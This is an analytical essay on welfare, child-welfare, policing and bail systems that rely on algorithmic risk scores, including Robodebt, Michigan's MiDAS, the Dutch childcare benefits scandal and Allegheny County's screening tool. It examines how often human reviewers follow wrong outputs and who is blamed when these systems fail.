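Centrelink, which pays Australian social security benefits, has to calculate them from what a person earned each fortnight. The tax office's records were less detailed, because an employer could report a worker's pay as a total for the financial year. For years, the department that ran Centrelink compared the two sets of records and had staff review the roughly 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer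 for exact details.

Robodebt replaced most of this work with software between 2015 and 2019. The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of her report's overview. The department planned 866,857 reviews for three past financial years, about 14 times as many per year as before. It now acted on much weaker discrepancies and attached a harsher consequence to each. Holmes pointed out that the 20,000 files staff had already reviewed for each year had probably yielded most of the money.

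The calculation, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out, had four steps:

1. The software took the person's wages from the tax office's records.
2. It divided them evenly among the fortnights of the year, or of whatever period the employer had given.
3. It compared the result with the income that the person had declared for each fortnight.
4. The department invited the person to explain any excess and, if they did not, demanded repayment.

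Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in total, then loses the job and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits while truthfully reporting no income. Suppose also that an income of A$1,000 a fortnight would have cancelled the benefit. If the employer reported the wages as covering the whole year, the software averages them to A$1,000 in every fortnight.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
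|---|---|---|
| Actual wages | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Wages assumed by the software | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$500 |

The department would demand A$6,500 from a person who owed nothing, and it could add a 10% penalty. The software also understates the person's wages in the first half of the year, but that error doesn't reduce the demand because they received no benefit then.

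Something very similar happened to Deanna Amato, whose 2019 court case led the government to concede that the practice was unlawful. She had worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and received a student benefit in the second. Uneven income like hers was common. Peter Whiteford, who studies social policy, analysed the government's data for the royal commission and summarised the results on the website Austaxpolicy. Among people with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year. Of those whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight.

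In the main online phase, which began in 2016, officials did not check the results. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the royal commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them. The department deliberately left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters and told staff to direct callers to the website.

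That left only the recipient able to catch the error. The website showed the employer's name and a gross income for a period. Many people confirmed the figure because it was their correct pay for the year, and nobody warned them that the department would average it. The debt notice didn't explain the calculation. Anyone who wanted to dispute it might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had advised people to keep them for six months. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had gone through the online phase.

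No official looked at the software's output and deferred to it, so "automation bias" is the wrong name for this. A manual version that the department ran in 2015 supports the same conclusion, because staff handled those cases themselves and still used the tax office's figures to raise a debt when someone did not respond.

Senior officials had not simply trusted a computer either. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law, and the proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging. When tribunal members set aside averaged debts, the department fixed those cases and carried on with the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, looked into the scheme in 2017 and was satisfied that it raised accurate debts. Officials had given him the 2014 advice together with an untrue explanation of why it no longer applied.

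Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 legally unfounded debts against 526,000 people. Some of these people had received too much in benefits. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) includes a category for people who owed at least as much as the government had collected when their debts were recalculated without relying on averaging alone. The share of people who owed nothing is therefore less certain than the number of debts that lacked a legal basis.

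The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled the remaining debts. A first class action brought another A$112 million in 2022. Evidence from the royal commission led to a second class action. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it, according to SBS. The proposed fixed payment for people who had repaid a wholly averaged debt was A$750 to A$1,750. People who can show that a debt contributed to illness or injury may claim up to A$50,000. The lawyers expected to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start on the individually assessed claims in mid-2028.

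### Fraud findings in Michigan

Robodebt accused people of owing money, but the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the US state's unemployment agency used for benefits, also decided whether they had committed fraud. Fraud requires intent, which wage records cannot show, and the agency could add a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefits. Claimants in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, alleged that MiDAS sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as an admission.

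*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports the state's later review of every fraud finding made between October 2013 and August 2015. The findings concerned 49,910 people. The agency re-examined 62,784 cases, excluding 4,955 that people had already appealed. Software alone had decided 40,195 of the re-examined cases, and the agency reversed 85% of them. In the other 22,589, the software had flagged the case to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44%. In total, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. The Associated Press (2017) reported that an earlier review of computer-made findings had put the error rate at 93%.

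The agency said that most of the people it cleared had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The 70% is therefore the error rate for fraud, and the error rate for overpayment was lower.

The investigators' work may not explain all of the difference between the 85% and 44% error rates, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. The 44% also excludes anyone whom an investigator cleared at the time, so it may understate how much investigators helped. Still, nearly half of the fraud findings in cases with a human reviewer were overturned on a second review.

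The investigators' errors are the best candidate for automation bias in the three cases. An earlier release, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in this group. The last column applies Jovchevski and colleagues' condition that contrary evidence must have been accessible.

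| Reason for the reversal | Share | Was contrary evidence within the investigator's reach? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% | The gap in the evidence was visible, but the agency accepted averages as proof |
| The agency contacted the claimant and learned something new | 15% | Perhaps, if the investigator had time to call |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | No |
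| There had been no overpayment | 5% | Probably |
| A hearing office sent the case back | 0.5% | Unclear |

Even if every investigator in the second and fourth rows neglected evidence they could have found, automation bias would account for only a fifth of the reversals. Most came from the same kind of wage averaging as in Australia. Someone who earns US$3,000 in January and claims benefits in March appears to have worked in March if the agency spreads the wages over 13 weeks. An investigator who accepted this was following the agency's practice, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed. The agency reversed such cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Many employers didn't, so some of the people it cleared may have worked while claiming.

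In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026), the head of an American anti-fraud organisation, divides the risks of such systems into flaws in the model and examiners' habits, such as relying too much on a risk score. In Michigan, the largest single cause was a flaw in what the agency counted as evidence, which fits neither category.

Michigan stopped letting software decide fraud cases in August 2015. By August 2017, it was refunding more than US$20.8 million. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the state's Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages for the violation of their right to due process, and the state agreed to settle for US$20 million later that year.

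### Nationality as a risk factor in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefits, began using a risk classification model in 2013 to decide which applications its staff should examine. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked. The model scored each application for the risk that it was inaccurate, and it adjusted itself over time without anyone reprogramming it. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher scores. The authority suspended the benefits of parents whom the model selected and investigated them.

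A civil servant then looked at the case without access to the information behind the score. They could read the application and ask for documents, but could not see that nationality had contributed to the suspicion, and so could not discount it. Parents knew even less, and when they asked which information was wrong or which document was missing, the authority often gave no answer.

According to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the odds of selection by the model were 8.39 times as high for people of foreign descent as for others in 2014, and 5.74 times as high in 2018. If the model had selected 1% of the other parents in 2014, it would have selected about 7.8% of those of foreign descent. These figures don't isolate the effect of the citizenship question, because income, family size and other inputs may also differ between the groups.

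The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in July 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the agency €2.75 million. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee found in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month.

The committee's main concern was how officials recovered money. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, or if a signature was missing, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back at once. A family that was a few hundred euros short could owe more than €10,000, and officials often treated the mistake as fraud. Amnesty adds that the fraud operation had to recover enough money to cover its costs, which gave the authority a reason to keep collecting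 even when the accusation was weak.

Automation bias may have played some part, since an official who knows only that a file is "high risk" may read an innocent mistake as dishonest. But nobody seems to have measured this, and in many cases the reviewer was right that the form contained an error. A reviewer who ignored the score would have found the same missing signature and applied the same recovery rule. The score mattered because it determined which families officials looked at, and so whose small mistakes led to ruin. Amnesty itself presents the model as only one part of the affair.

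Tens of thousands of parents were eventually able to claim compensation, usually starting with a fixed €30,000. Amnesty objected that the scheme offered no effective redress for the discrimination itself. In May 2026 a commission called for an end to data-driven fraud profiling, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). Amsterdam, by contrast, had tried to build a fair fraud model.

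### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that the last human in an automated process often takes the blame for failures that the person barely controlled. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its designers, by leaving the operator with the blame.

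One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots misjudged what the aircraft was doing. Public accounts concentrated on their errors. Elish gives more weight to the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency. She is describing Bainbridge's irony, but she also considers who bears the consequences.

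Her argument is also a reason to be careful with the term "automation bias", which implies that the fault lies in the reviewer's mind. Training Michigan's investigators to trust computers less would not have changed the averaging practice. In the online phase of Robodebt, there was no official to blame, because the department had given the job of checking to the recipients, who were then blamed for not responding.

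Taken too far, this argument would excuse anyone who works with a machine. Some reviewers have the time and evidence to check a machine's output but don't, and the test that Jovchevski and colleagues propose helps to identify them. A Michigan investigator who confirmed fraud where the file showed no overpayment would fail the test, while a Dutch official who could not see the reasons for a score would pass it, at least as far as the score was concerned.

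Senior officials are sometimes held responsible. The Robodebt royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in March 2026 that two of them, both former senior officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues preparing the cabinet submission in 2015, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, and it referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions were not admissible in a criminal court. Both findings concern what officials told other people, which fits Paul Henman's description of Robodebt as "not a techno-failure" in the title of a 2025 article.

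### The case for automating, and the reply

One reason the agencies automated was cost. The Australian government expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and paying staff to read every file and phone every employer is expensive. Another reason was the money that existing checks missed. The journalist Pluta (2011) reported that an audit in Michigan that year, before MiDAS, found that the agency's mistakes had cost an estimated US$260 million and that it had failed to detect some fraud.

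Michigan also shows that an agency can do harm by checking too little. When the pandemic began, its unemployment agency had to choose between paying quickly and avoiding overpayments, and it chose speed. WKAR's *Auditor General's report finds UIA overpaid nearly $4 billion in unemployment claims* (2021) reports the auditors' estimate of US$3.9 billion in overpayments. Bridge Michigan describes a later audit that put payments to ineligible or potentially ineligible people at US$10.2 billion. The eligibility rules changed several times in those months, so much of this was probably due to confusion rather than fraud, but the losses were real. An agency that never acts on a flag also harms taxpayers and the programme's reputation.

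Human judgement is also uneven, as the bail studies described earlier show. O'Sullivan notes that the Dutch government presented its model as an objective replacement for officials' discretion. The model plainly wasn't objective, but officials' discretion was no better. In Equinet's figures for 2014, the highest odds ratio, 16.10, was for a team of investigators who pursued childcare agencies suspected of helping parents to cheat. This may be partly because suspicion of an agency serving mainly immigrant families would fall on all of them at once. Still, the figures don't support the idea that the authority would have treated people equally without the model.

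Carney puts the total of refunds, cancelled debts and settlements under the Australian scheme at A$2.4 billion, more than its budget package was supposed to save. The amount of welfare fraud was in dispute. Holmes wrote in her preface that the evidence showed it to be minuscule, according to a summary by Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT.

The stronger reply is that the agencies were defending automation when the problem was that they had no right to apply the rules they used. Australian law required actual fortnightly income, the US Department of Labor disallowed quarterly averages as proof, and the Dutch use of nationality was unlawful. A more accurate model or a more alert reviewer would not have fixed any of these defects. A clerk applying the same rules would have reached many of the same results, but more slowly.

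However, the illegality of averaging does not fully explain what went wrong. If Parliament had changed the law to allow it, Robodebt would still have demanded A$6,500 from a person who owed nothing. Averaging was also bad evidence, and Whiteford's data show that the government had the information to know this. Speed mattered too, because the online system went from about 1,000 people in its trial to 20,000 letters a week. A mistake that a clerk might have made a few times a day therefore reached tens of thousands of people before anyone could stop it.

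Australia's earlier practice provides the best evidence for the institutional view. The department had matched tax and benefit records for years and found the same kind of discrepancies, which it used as a reason for an officer to ask questions. The disaster came after it began treating a discrepancy as proof unless the recipient refuted it. The comparison is imperfect because the number of cases rose at the same time, but the data and arithmetic were largely the same. Staff had already used averaging in limited circumstances, often after the person agreed that it matched their actual earnings.

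Three scandals cannot show how common the problem is. They came to light because the sums were large and because claimants, lawyers and journalists spent years uncovering them. An agency that used equally poor evidence to delay a payment by two weeks, or to ask for one more form, would probably never face a royal commission.

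## How often working professionals follow a wrong score

Professionals may often agree with a system because it is usually right, so their rate of agreement doesn't show how often they follow its mistakes.

Suppose a system gives advice on 1,000 cases and is wrong in 100, and staff override it in 50. They agree with it in 95% of cases, but they could have followed anywhere from 50 to 100 of its wrong outputs, depending on how many of the overrides were in cases it got wrong.

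| Where the overrides fall | Wrong outputs followed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All on wrong outputs | 50 of 100 | 0 of 900 |
| At random | 95 of 100 | 45 of 900 |
| All on correct outputs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 900 |

Researchers also need to know what staff would have decided without the system, since people and software often make the same mistake independently, as the Spanish family doctors did.

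It is hard to tell which risk scores were wrong. If a child with a predicted 5% risk of harm is later harmed, the score may still have been correct, because about one in 20 children with that level of risk will be harmed. When a software fault causes wrong scores, researchers can identify them by comparing the score on the screen with the one that the same model should have produced.

### A display fault at a child-welfare hotline

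Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has had such a fault. Screeners on its child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible neglect or maltreatment the county will investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records on the family. One model predicts whether someone will report the child again, and another predicts whether the county will remove the child from home. The screener sees the highest score for any child in the report.

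During the period studied, a removal score of 18 or more also produced a "mandatory" flag, but a screener could still decline to investigate if a supervisor agreed.

Because of the fault, some database queries that supplied the score's inputs returned zero instead of the true value, so a family with several earlier cases could look as if it had none. The screeners did not know about the fault. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, report that it lasted until February 2019.

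*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with scores recalculated from the correct inputs. It left out reports that the law required the county to investigate. Of the reports with a mandatory flag, screeners sent 66% for investigation. Of those where the flag was a mistake, they sent 57%.

The 57% is not a rate of over-reliance, because screeners investigated about 45% of all the reports in the study and would have investigated many of the wrongly flagged ones anyway. Comparing reports with similar displayed scores is more informative. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The two rates would have been the same if screeners had simply followed the displayed score.

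In a later version of the paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used a somewhat different sample of 10,946 reports and a more careful statistical model. Their counts show that the displayed score was usually wrong, though often only slightly:

| Displayed score | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 | 53% |
| Correct | 2,458 | 22% |
| Too high | 2,652 | 24% |

Some of these differences arose because information about the adults in a case changed after the call, and not from the fault itself.

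Of the 2,849 reports that should have had a mandatory flag, 1,958 (69%) did not. Screeners investigated these about as often as the correctly flagged ones, which is good evidence that they did not treat a missing flag as a sign of safety. However, this was an easier test than it sounds, because most of these reports still displayed fairly high scores, and only about 10% of the scores were off by more than 5 points.

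### Why the fault was not a clean experiment

The fault did not affect reports at random. Among reports with the same recalculated score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. A low displayed score is very unlikely to have made screeners more worried, so the affected families were probably in more danger than even the corrected score indicated. After an investigation, the county was also more likely to offer these families services or reopen an earlier case.

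This could hide some automation bias. Suppose the low displayed score reduced investigations by 10 percentage points, while the greater danger to these children raised them by 20. Researchers would see only a 10-point rise and could not detect the score's influence. The study therefore rules out blind following, but a wrong score may still have swayed some decisions.

When scores were too high, screeners investigated reports slightly more often than when scores were correct, but the families were no less likely to receive services afterwards, so the extra investigations may have been justified. When a mandatory flag was displayed by mistake, screeners seemed more likely to investigate than for similar reports without a flag. These investigations were less likely to lead to services, which suggests that more of them were unnecessary.

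There were only 41 such reports, and the rise in investigations was not statistically significant by the researchers' standard. Still, commission errors would plausibly be more common here, because screeners could ignore a high score they doubted but had to persuade a supervisor if they doubted a mandatory flag.

### What let screeners compensate

Screeners had taken the call, so they knew what the caller had alleged and could ask questions. They could also open the county's records, which still showed the family's correct history. Screeners spent 25 to 35 minutes on an average call, including the written report, according to Cheng and Chouldechova.

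The screeners may never have noticed that a score was wrong. A screener who read about three earlier investigations and decided to order a fourth would have compensated for the error without suspecting it. But this depended on the county's records being right, so the result may not hold where records are skewed.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that training also helped, because many screeners had learned to read the records before the tool existed. They are less sure whether the lack of an explanation on the screen helped. A list of the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but it might also have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the file. The study could not test these factors separately.

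Cheng and Chouldechova studied how screeners' experience related to their use of a hotline's risk score. They examined 28,736 reports handled by 76 screeners between December 2016 and December 2019. Eleven were senior staff who had worked at the hotline before it began using the tool, 16 were regular staff who had started later, and 49 were temporary. The newer staff's decisions stayed closer to the displayed score. Senior staff investigated more reports at almost every score, and this difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the allegations and other case details.

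But Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that senior staff were better at compensating for the fault. This counts somewhat against the idea that practice without the tool protected children. The more likely explanation is access to the call and the records, which all the screeners had. The study included few senior screeners, though, so it could have missed a modest difference.

Staying closer to the score is not necessarily a mistake. The researchers had no reliable measure of which children were at risk, so they could not tell whether senior or newer staff made better decisions. They also could not separate the effect of length of service from the effect of having learned the job without a score. If learning without a score helps staff resist wrong scores, the hotline will gradually lose that protection as its senior staff leave.

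### Caseworkers who explain the score away

Two studies from January 2026 suggest that risk scores often have little effect on child-welfare decisions. Both measure how much staff follow scores in general, because neither had a set of scores known to be wrong.

For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a scoring tool. Teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment, for an average of about 12 minutes each. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see the score, which ran from 1 to 20. The teams that could see it discussed each report and reached a view before opening the score.

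If the score agreed with them, they said so and moved on. They mostly disregarded scores in the middle of the range, which didn't help them choose between investigating a report and closing it. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". For each score, the screen also showed the share of children the county would probably remove from home within two years, from under 5% for scores below 9 to 35% for a score of 20. The teams never discussed those percentages, although they could have used them to set a threshold.

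When a score contradicted the team's judgment, the team usually discussed what was wrong with the score. Caseworkers argued that it gave too much weight to a family's past and left out the current report. They were right about the report, but they also thought that parents' criminal records raised the score, and the model used neither. Some overrides were therefore based on a mistaken idea of how the tool worked.

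Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In both, the team had meant to close the report until it saw a high score (16 in one case, 20 in the other). Across the reports, they found no significant association between the score and the decision.

This is a form of selective adherence, although the study did not link it to beliefs about a particular group. It also limits automation bias, because a wrong score can't mislead many people if they rarely change their minds because of a score. However, the caseworkers knew that researchers were filming them and may have argued more carefully than usual. They were also new to the tool, and people could come to rely on it more after a few years.

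### A score that some meetings could not see

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studthe use of a similar tool that a large county in the western United States introduced in December 2021. For technical reasons, teams that met in the morning could see the score and teams that met in the afternoon could not, which created something close to an experiment. The data cover 2020 to 2023 and contain about 130,000 records, one for each child in each report.

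The score had modest effects. In the most complete statistical model, which adjusted for the supervisor, the allegations and other factors, teams that used the score were about 9 percentage points less likely to investigate low-risk and medium-risk children. Without those adjustments, the difference was about 14 points. Using the score did not make teams more likely to investigate high-risk children. The score's influence also faded over time, even though teams seemed to consult it more often, so a record of who opened a score would be a poor measure of who followed it.

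The county also gave each score a colour. The researchers compared children on either side of each of the four boundaries between colours, much as the Stanford study did at its alert threshold. Investigations became more common where orange changed to red. Two of the other boundaries made no difference, and the lowest one shifted decisions in the unexpected direction. The orange-red result suggests that some people followed the colour itself, but the evidence is weak because only one of the four boundaries showed this effect.

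The design has a serious problem. Because the timestamps were unreliable, the researchers could not tell morning meetings from afternoon ones in the period before the tool's launch, so the two may have differed all along. The abstract describes a comparison of how morning and afternoon decisions changed when the tool arrived, but according to the paper's discussion of limitations, that comparison was impossible.

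Afterwards, morning teams investigated 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. The teams also saw somewhat different kinds of reports. Facilitators could choose whether to consult the score, which makes comparisons based on actual use even weaker. Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge that their study falls short of a randomised trial. Vaithianathan's research centre also helped to develop the Douglas County tool, so an independent replication would be useful, although the small and fading effects they found do not favour the tool.

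### Systems that staff almost never override

Police in Spain and employment offices in Poland have overridden their systems far less often. Spain's VioGén, in use since 2007, rates the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a standard questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level that determines how much protection the police provide. In a 2022 audit, the Eticas Foundation, which examines algorithms, reported that officers kept the automatic rating in 95% of cases.

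This is partly because officers could raise a rating but not lower it, so the 95% includes every woman whom an officer would have rated lower. If the software rated 10% of women too low, officers who raised 5% of ratings could have corrected at most half of those mistakes.

Satariano and Toll Pifarré of the New York Times reported in 2024 on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. VioGén had rated 55 of the women at low or negligible risk. These deaths show that a mistaken low rating can be fatal, but not how often officers had reason to doubt the rating. Measuring that would also require data on women whose ratings officers raised and who survived, perhaps because of the extra protection.

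From 2014, Poland's employment offices used a computerised interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that staff changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. The government abandoned the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against how it was regulated.

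According to accounts of the Polish system, the figure was low because staff had little time to consider each case and feared trouble with their supervisors, and because some regarded the computer's result as objective. Trust is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Niklas wrote in 2019 that, in an official survey, 44% of staff called the profiling useless in their daily work. Many of them must still have left the profile unchanged, much like the Canadian judges and lawyers who used tools they didn't consider reliable.

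In both systems, the officer or clerk entered the answers that the software used to calculate its result. Someone who believed those answers had less reason to be surprised by the result than an Allegheny screener who had heard something alarming on the phone. A clerk who wanted a different profile could also have entered a different answer, which would not count as an override. The published rates therefore cannot be used to tell whether staff deferred to the software, agreed with it, or entered answers to get the result they wanted.

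### Arrests after face-recognition matches

Police can use face-recognition software to search a database for people who look like an unknown suspect in an image. They are supposed to treat a match as a lead to investigate. In January 2025, MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer of the Washington Post counted at least eight people in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested after a match. More cases have come to light since.

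These cases are useful because we know that the output was wrong, and often which evidence would have shown this. The Post found that police had failed to check alibis in most of the eight cases. In some, they had also neglected evidence such as fingerprints, or physical differences between the suspect and the person they arrested. When Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking in 2023, she was eight months pregnant, and the woman in the video was not visibly pregnant.

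New York police arrested Trevis Williams in 2025, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. Anyone could have seen the mismatch by comparing him with the description. His phone's location data also indicated that he was miles away during the crime, but checking it required a further step that investigators did not take in time.

Police often did make one check, by showing the match to a witness in a photo line-up. This check is much weaker than it seems because the software picks people who look like the suspect, so an innocent person it picks is likely to be the most similar face in the line-up. The person who picked out Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in 2020, had seen only the security video, not the theft itself. An officer who makes a wrongful arrest after such a check may be deferring to the witness as much as to the software, so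 the blame is hard to divide.

The Post also examined 23 police departments with detailed records of their use of face recognition. Fifteen had arrested people after a match, without independent evidence linking them to the crime. This suggests the practice extends beyond a few careless detectives, but it does not show how common such arrests are within each department.

Nobody counts the wrong matches that officers rejected, so the arrests can't give a rate. Eight arrests could mean that police followed one wrong match in ten or one in a thousand, depending on whether there were 80 wrong matches or 8,000. Detroit's police chief, James Craig, said in 2020 that the software alone would misidentify people about 96% of the time. His figure was rough and unmeasured, but if it was even close, investigators in his department must have discarded many matches. But the count of arrests is surely too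 low, because some defendants never learn that police used the software, and an innocent person who accepts a plea bargain may never appear in the statistics.

### Conditions that go with deference

The systems differ in what staff could see and in what they had to do to disagree:

| System | How staff treated the output | Evidence apart from the output | Obstacle to disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
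| Allegheny, mandatory flags | Declined to investigate 34% | The call and the family's records | Supervisor's approval |
| Douglas County | Two known changes of mind because of a score | Report, records and team discussion | No formal obstacle, though some worry about a supervisor's review |
| VioGén | Kept 95% of ratings | The woman's account and the officer's enquiries | No power to lower a rating |
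| Polish profiling | Kept more than 99% of profiles | Mostly the same interview | Little time, fear of supervisors |
| Face recognition | Unknown | Alibis, fingerprints, physical description | Extra investigative work |

People seem to defer least to a score when they have their own evidence and form a view before or while they see the score. This fits the laboratory work described earlier and the intensive-care simulation. It also fits the face-recognition cases, in which investigators had no suspect of their own before they got the software's match, and contrary evidence took effort to collect.

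Rules and supervisors probably matter too, since the only hint of commission errors with flags in Allegheny came where an override needed approval. Lack of time is less convincing as a general explanation, because the Colorado teams spent about 12 minutes on a report and the teams in the western county had about 15 at most, yet neither simply followed the score. A short discussion may be enough if the team already has the relevant records.

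These comparisons span different jobs in different countries, so an effect that seems to come from one of these conditions could come from another. Child-welfare workers may also be unusual, because they are professionally trained to judge families and may fear missing a child in danger more than ordering a needless investigation.

To measure the rate properly, an agency would have to record the worker's first judgement, the score and the final decision, in that order, for every case, including those where the worker agreed with the system. It could withhold the score in a random share of cases to see what staff decide without it. Experienced reviewers who hadn't seen the score could re-examine a random sample of decisions to find wrong scores without planting them in real cases. After a software fault, an agency could also recalculate the scores and let outsiders study the decisions, as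 Allegheny County did. Police could keep a similar log of every face-recognition match, with the checks they made and the reason they pursued or dropped it.

Such a study would have to be large. If it included 41 wrong outputs, the number of mistaken flags in Allegheny, and staff followed about half of them, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to 5 points would need nearly 400 wrong outputs. If one output in ten is wrong, reviewers would have to examine almost 4,000 cases to find that many.

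## Whether human review narrows or widens unequal treatment

Suppose a score flags 10% of the people in group A who should not be flagged and 20% of such people in group B, and staff review every flag before acting on it. If reviewers catch half of the wrong flags in each group, 5% of these people in group A and 10% in group B still face an unjustified investigation or detention. The gap falls from 10 percentage points to 5, but group B's risk is still twice group A's. If reviewers instead catch 60% of the wrong flags in group A and only 30% in group B, the shares are 4% and 14%. The gap is then 10 points, the same as without review, and group B's risk is 3.5 times group A's.

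| Wrong flags caught in A | Wrong flags caught in B | Left in A | Left in B | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 2 |
| 60% | 30% | 4% | 14% | 10 points | 3.5 |
| 60% | 40% | 4% | 12% | 8 points | 3 |
| 50% | 75% | 5% | 5% | None | 1 |

When reviewers catch 60% in A and 40% in B, the gap shrinks but the ratio grows, so two researchers could report opposite results about the same reviewers. With these starting rates, the gap shrinks if the catch rate in B is more than half the catch rate in A, but the ratio shrinks only if the catch rate is higher in B than in A. Group B is better off with any of these reviewers than with none, even when the ratio grows.

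Reviewers can add mistakes as well as remove them. Suppose they catch half of the wrong flags in both groups, but also wrongly act against 2% of unflagged people in group A and 6% in group B. Unjustified actions then reach 6.8% of group A and 14.8% of group B. A study of flagged people alone would miss the part of this gap that comes from actions against unflagged people.

### Judges who accept leniency unevenly

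Kentucky has used a formula to assess defendants before trial since 1976. In the version that took effect in March 2011, a score of up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, according to McKay's article for the Minneapolis Fed. A state law from the same year made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but judges could override it.

The economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions made with risk scores in a 2019 working paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*. According to a summary in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), the decisions became more racially unequal than judges' earlier decisions and than the recommendations alone would have produced. Judges overrode the lenient default more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar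 White ones.

Albright also found that judges in counties with a larger White population adopted the lenient default more readily. This can widen a statewide gap even if every judge treats Black and White defendants alike. Suppose two judges each release half of their defendants. One sees 900 White and 100 Black defendants and raises her release rate to 80%. The other sees 500 of each and raises his to 60%. Together they now release 73% of White defendants and 63% of Black defendants, up from 50% of each.

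Such differences between judges seem to be large. A 2018 brief from the American Constitution Society describes "tremendous variation" in how closely judges in Kentucky and Virginia followed the advice. The advice had little effect on overall incarceration in either state.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that in borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%. This is consistent with Albright's explanation that judges expect less blame for a release that goes badly if the system recommended it. If so, a judge who still fears blame for releasing a Black defendant, or who thinks the advice is wrong about him, will be less likely to follow a lenient recommendation for him than for a White defendant with the same score.

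Virginia gave judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In an early version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac reported that judges followed advice to be lenient more often when the defendant was White. Yet they found no evidence that racial disparities grew across the state, according to *Virginia Judges, 1; Artificial Intelligence, 0*, a post on the state politics blog Bacon's Rebellion. Both findings can be true if judges had already been more lenient towards White defendants, because following the score unevenly would then preserve the existing gap.

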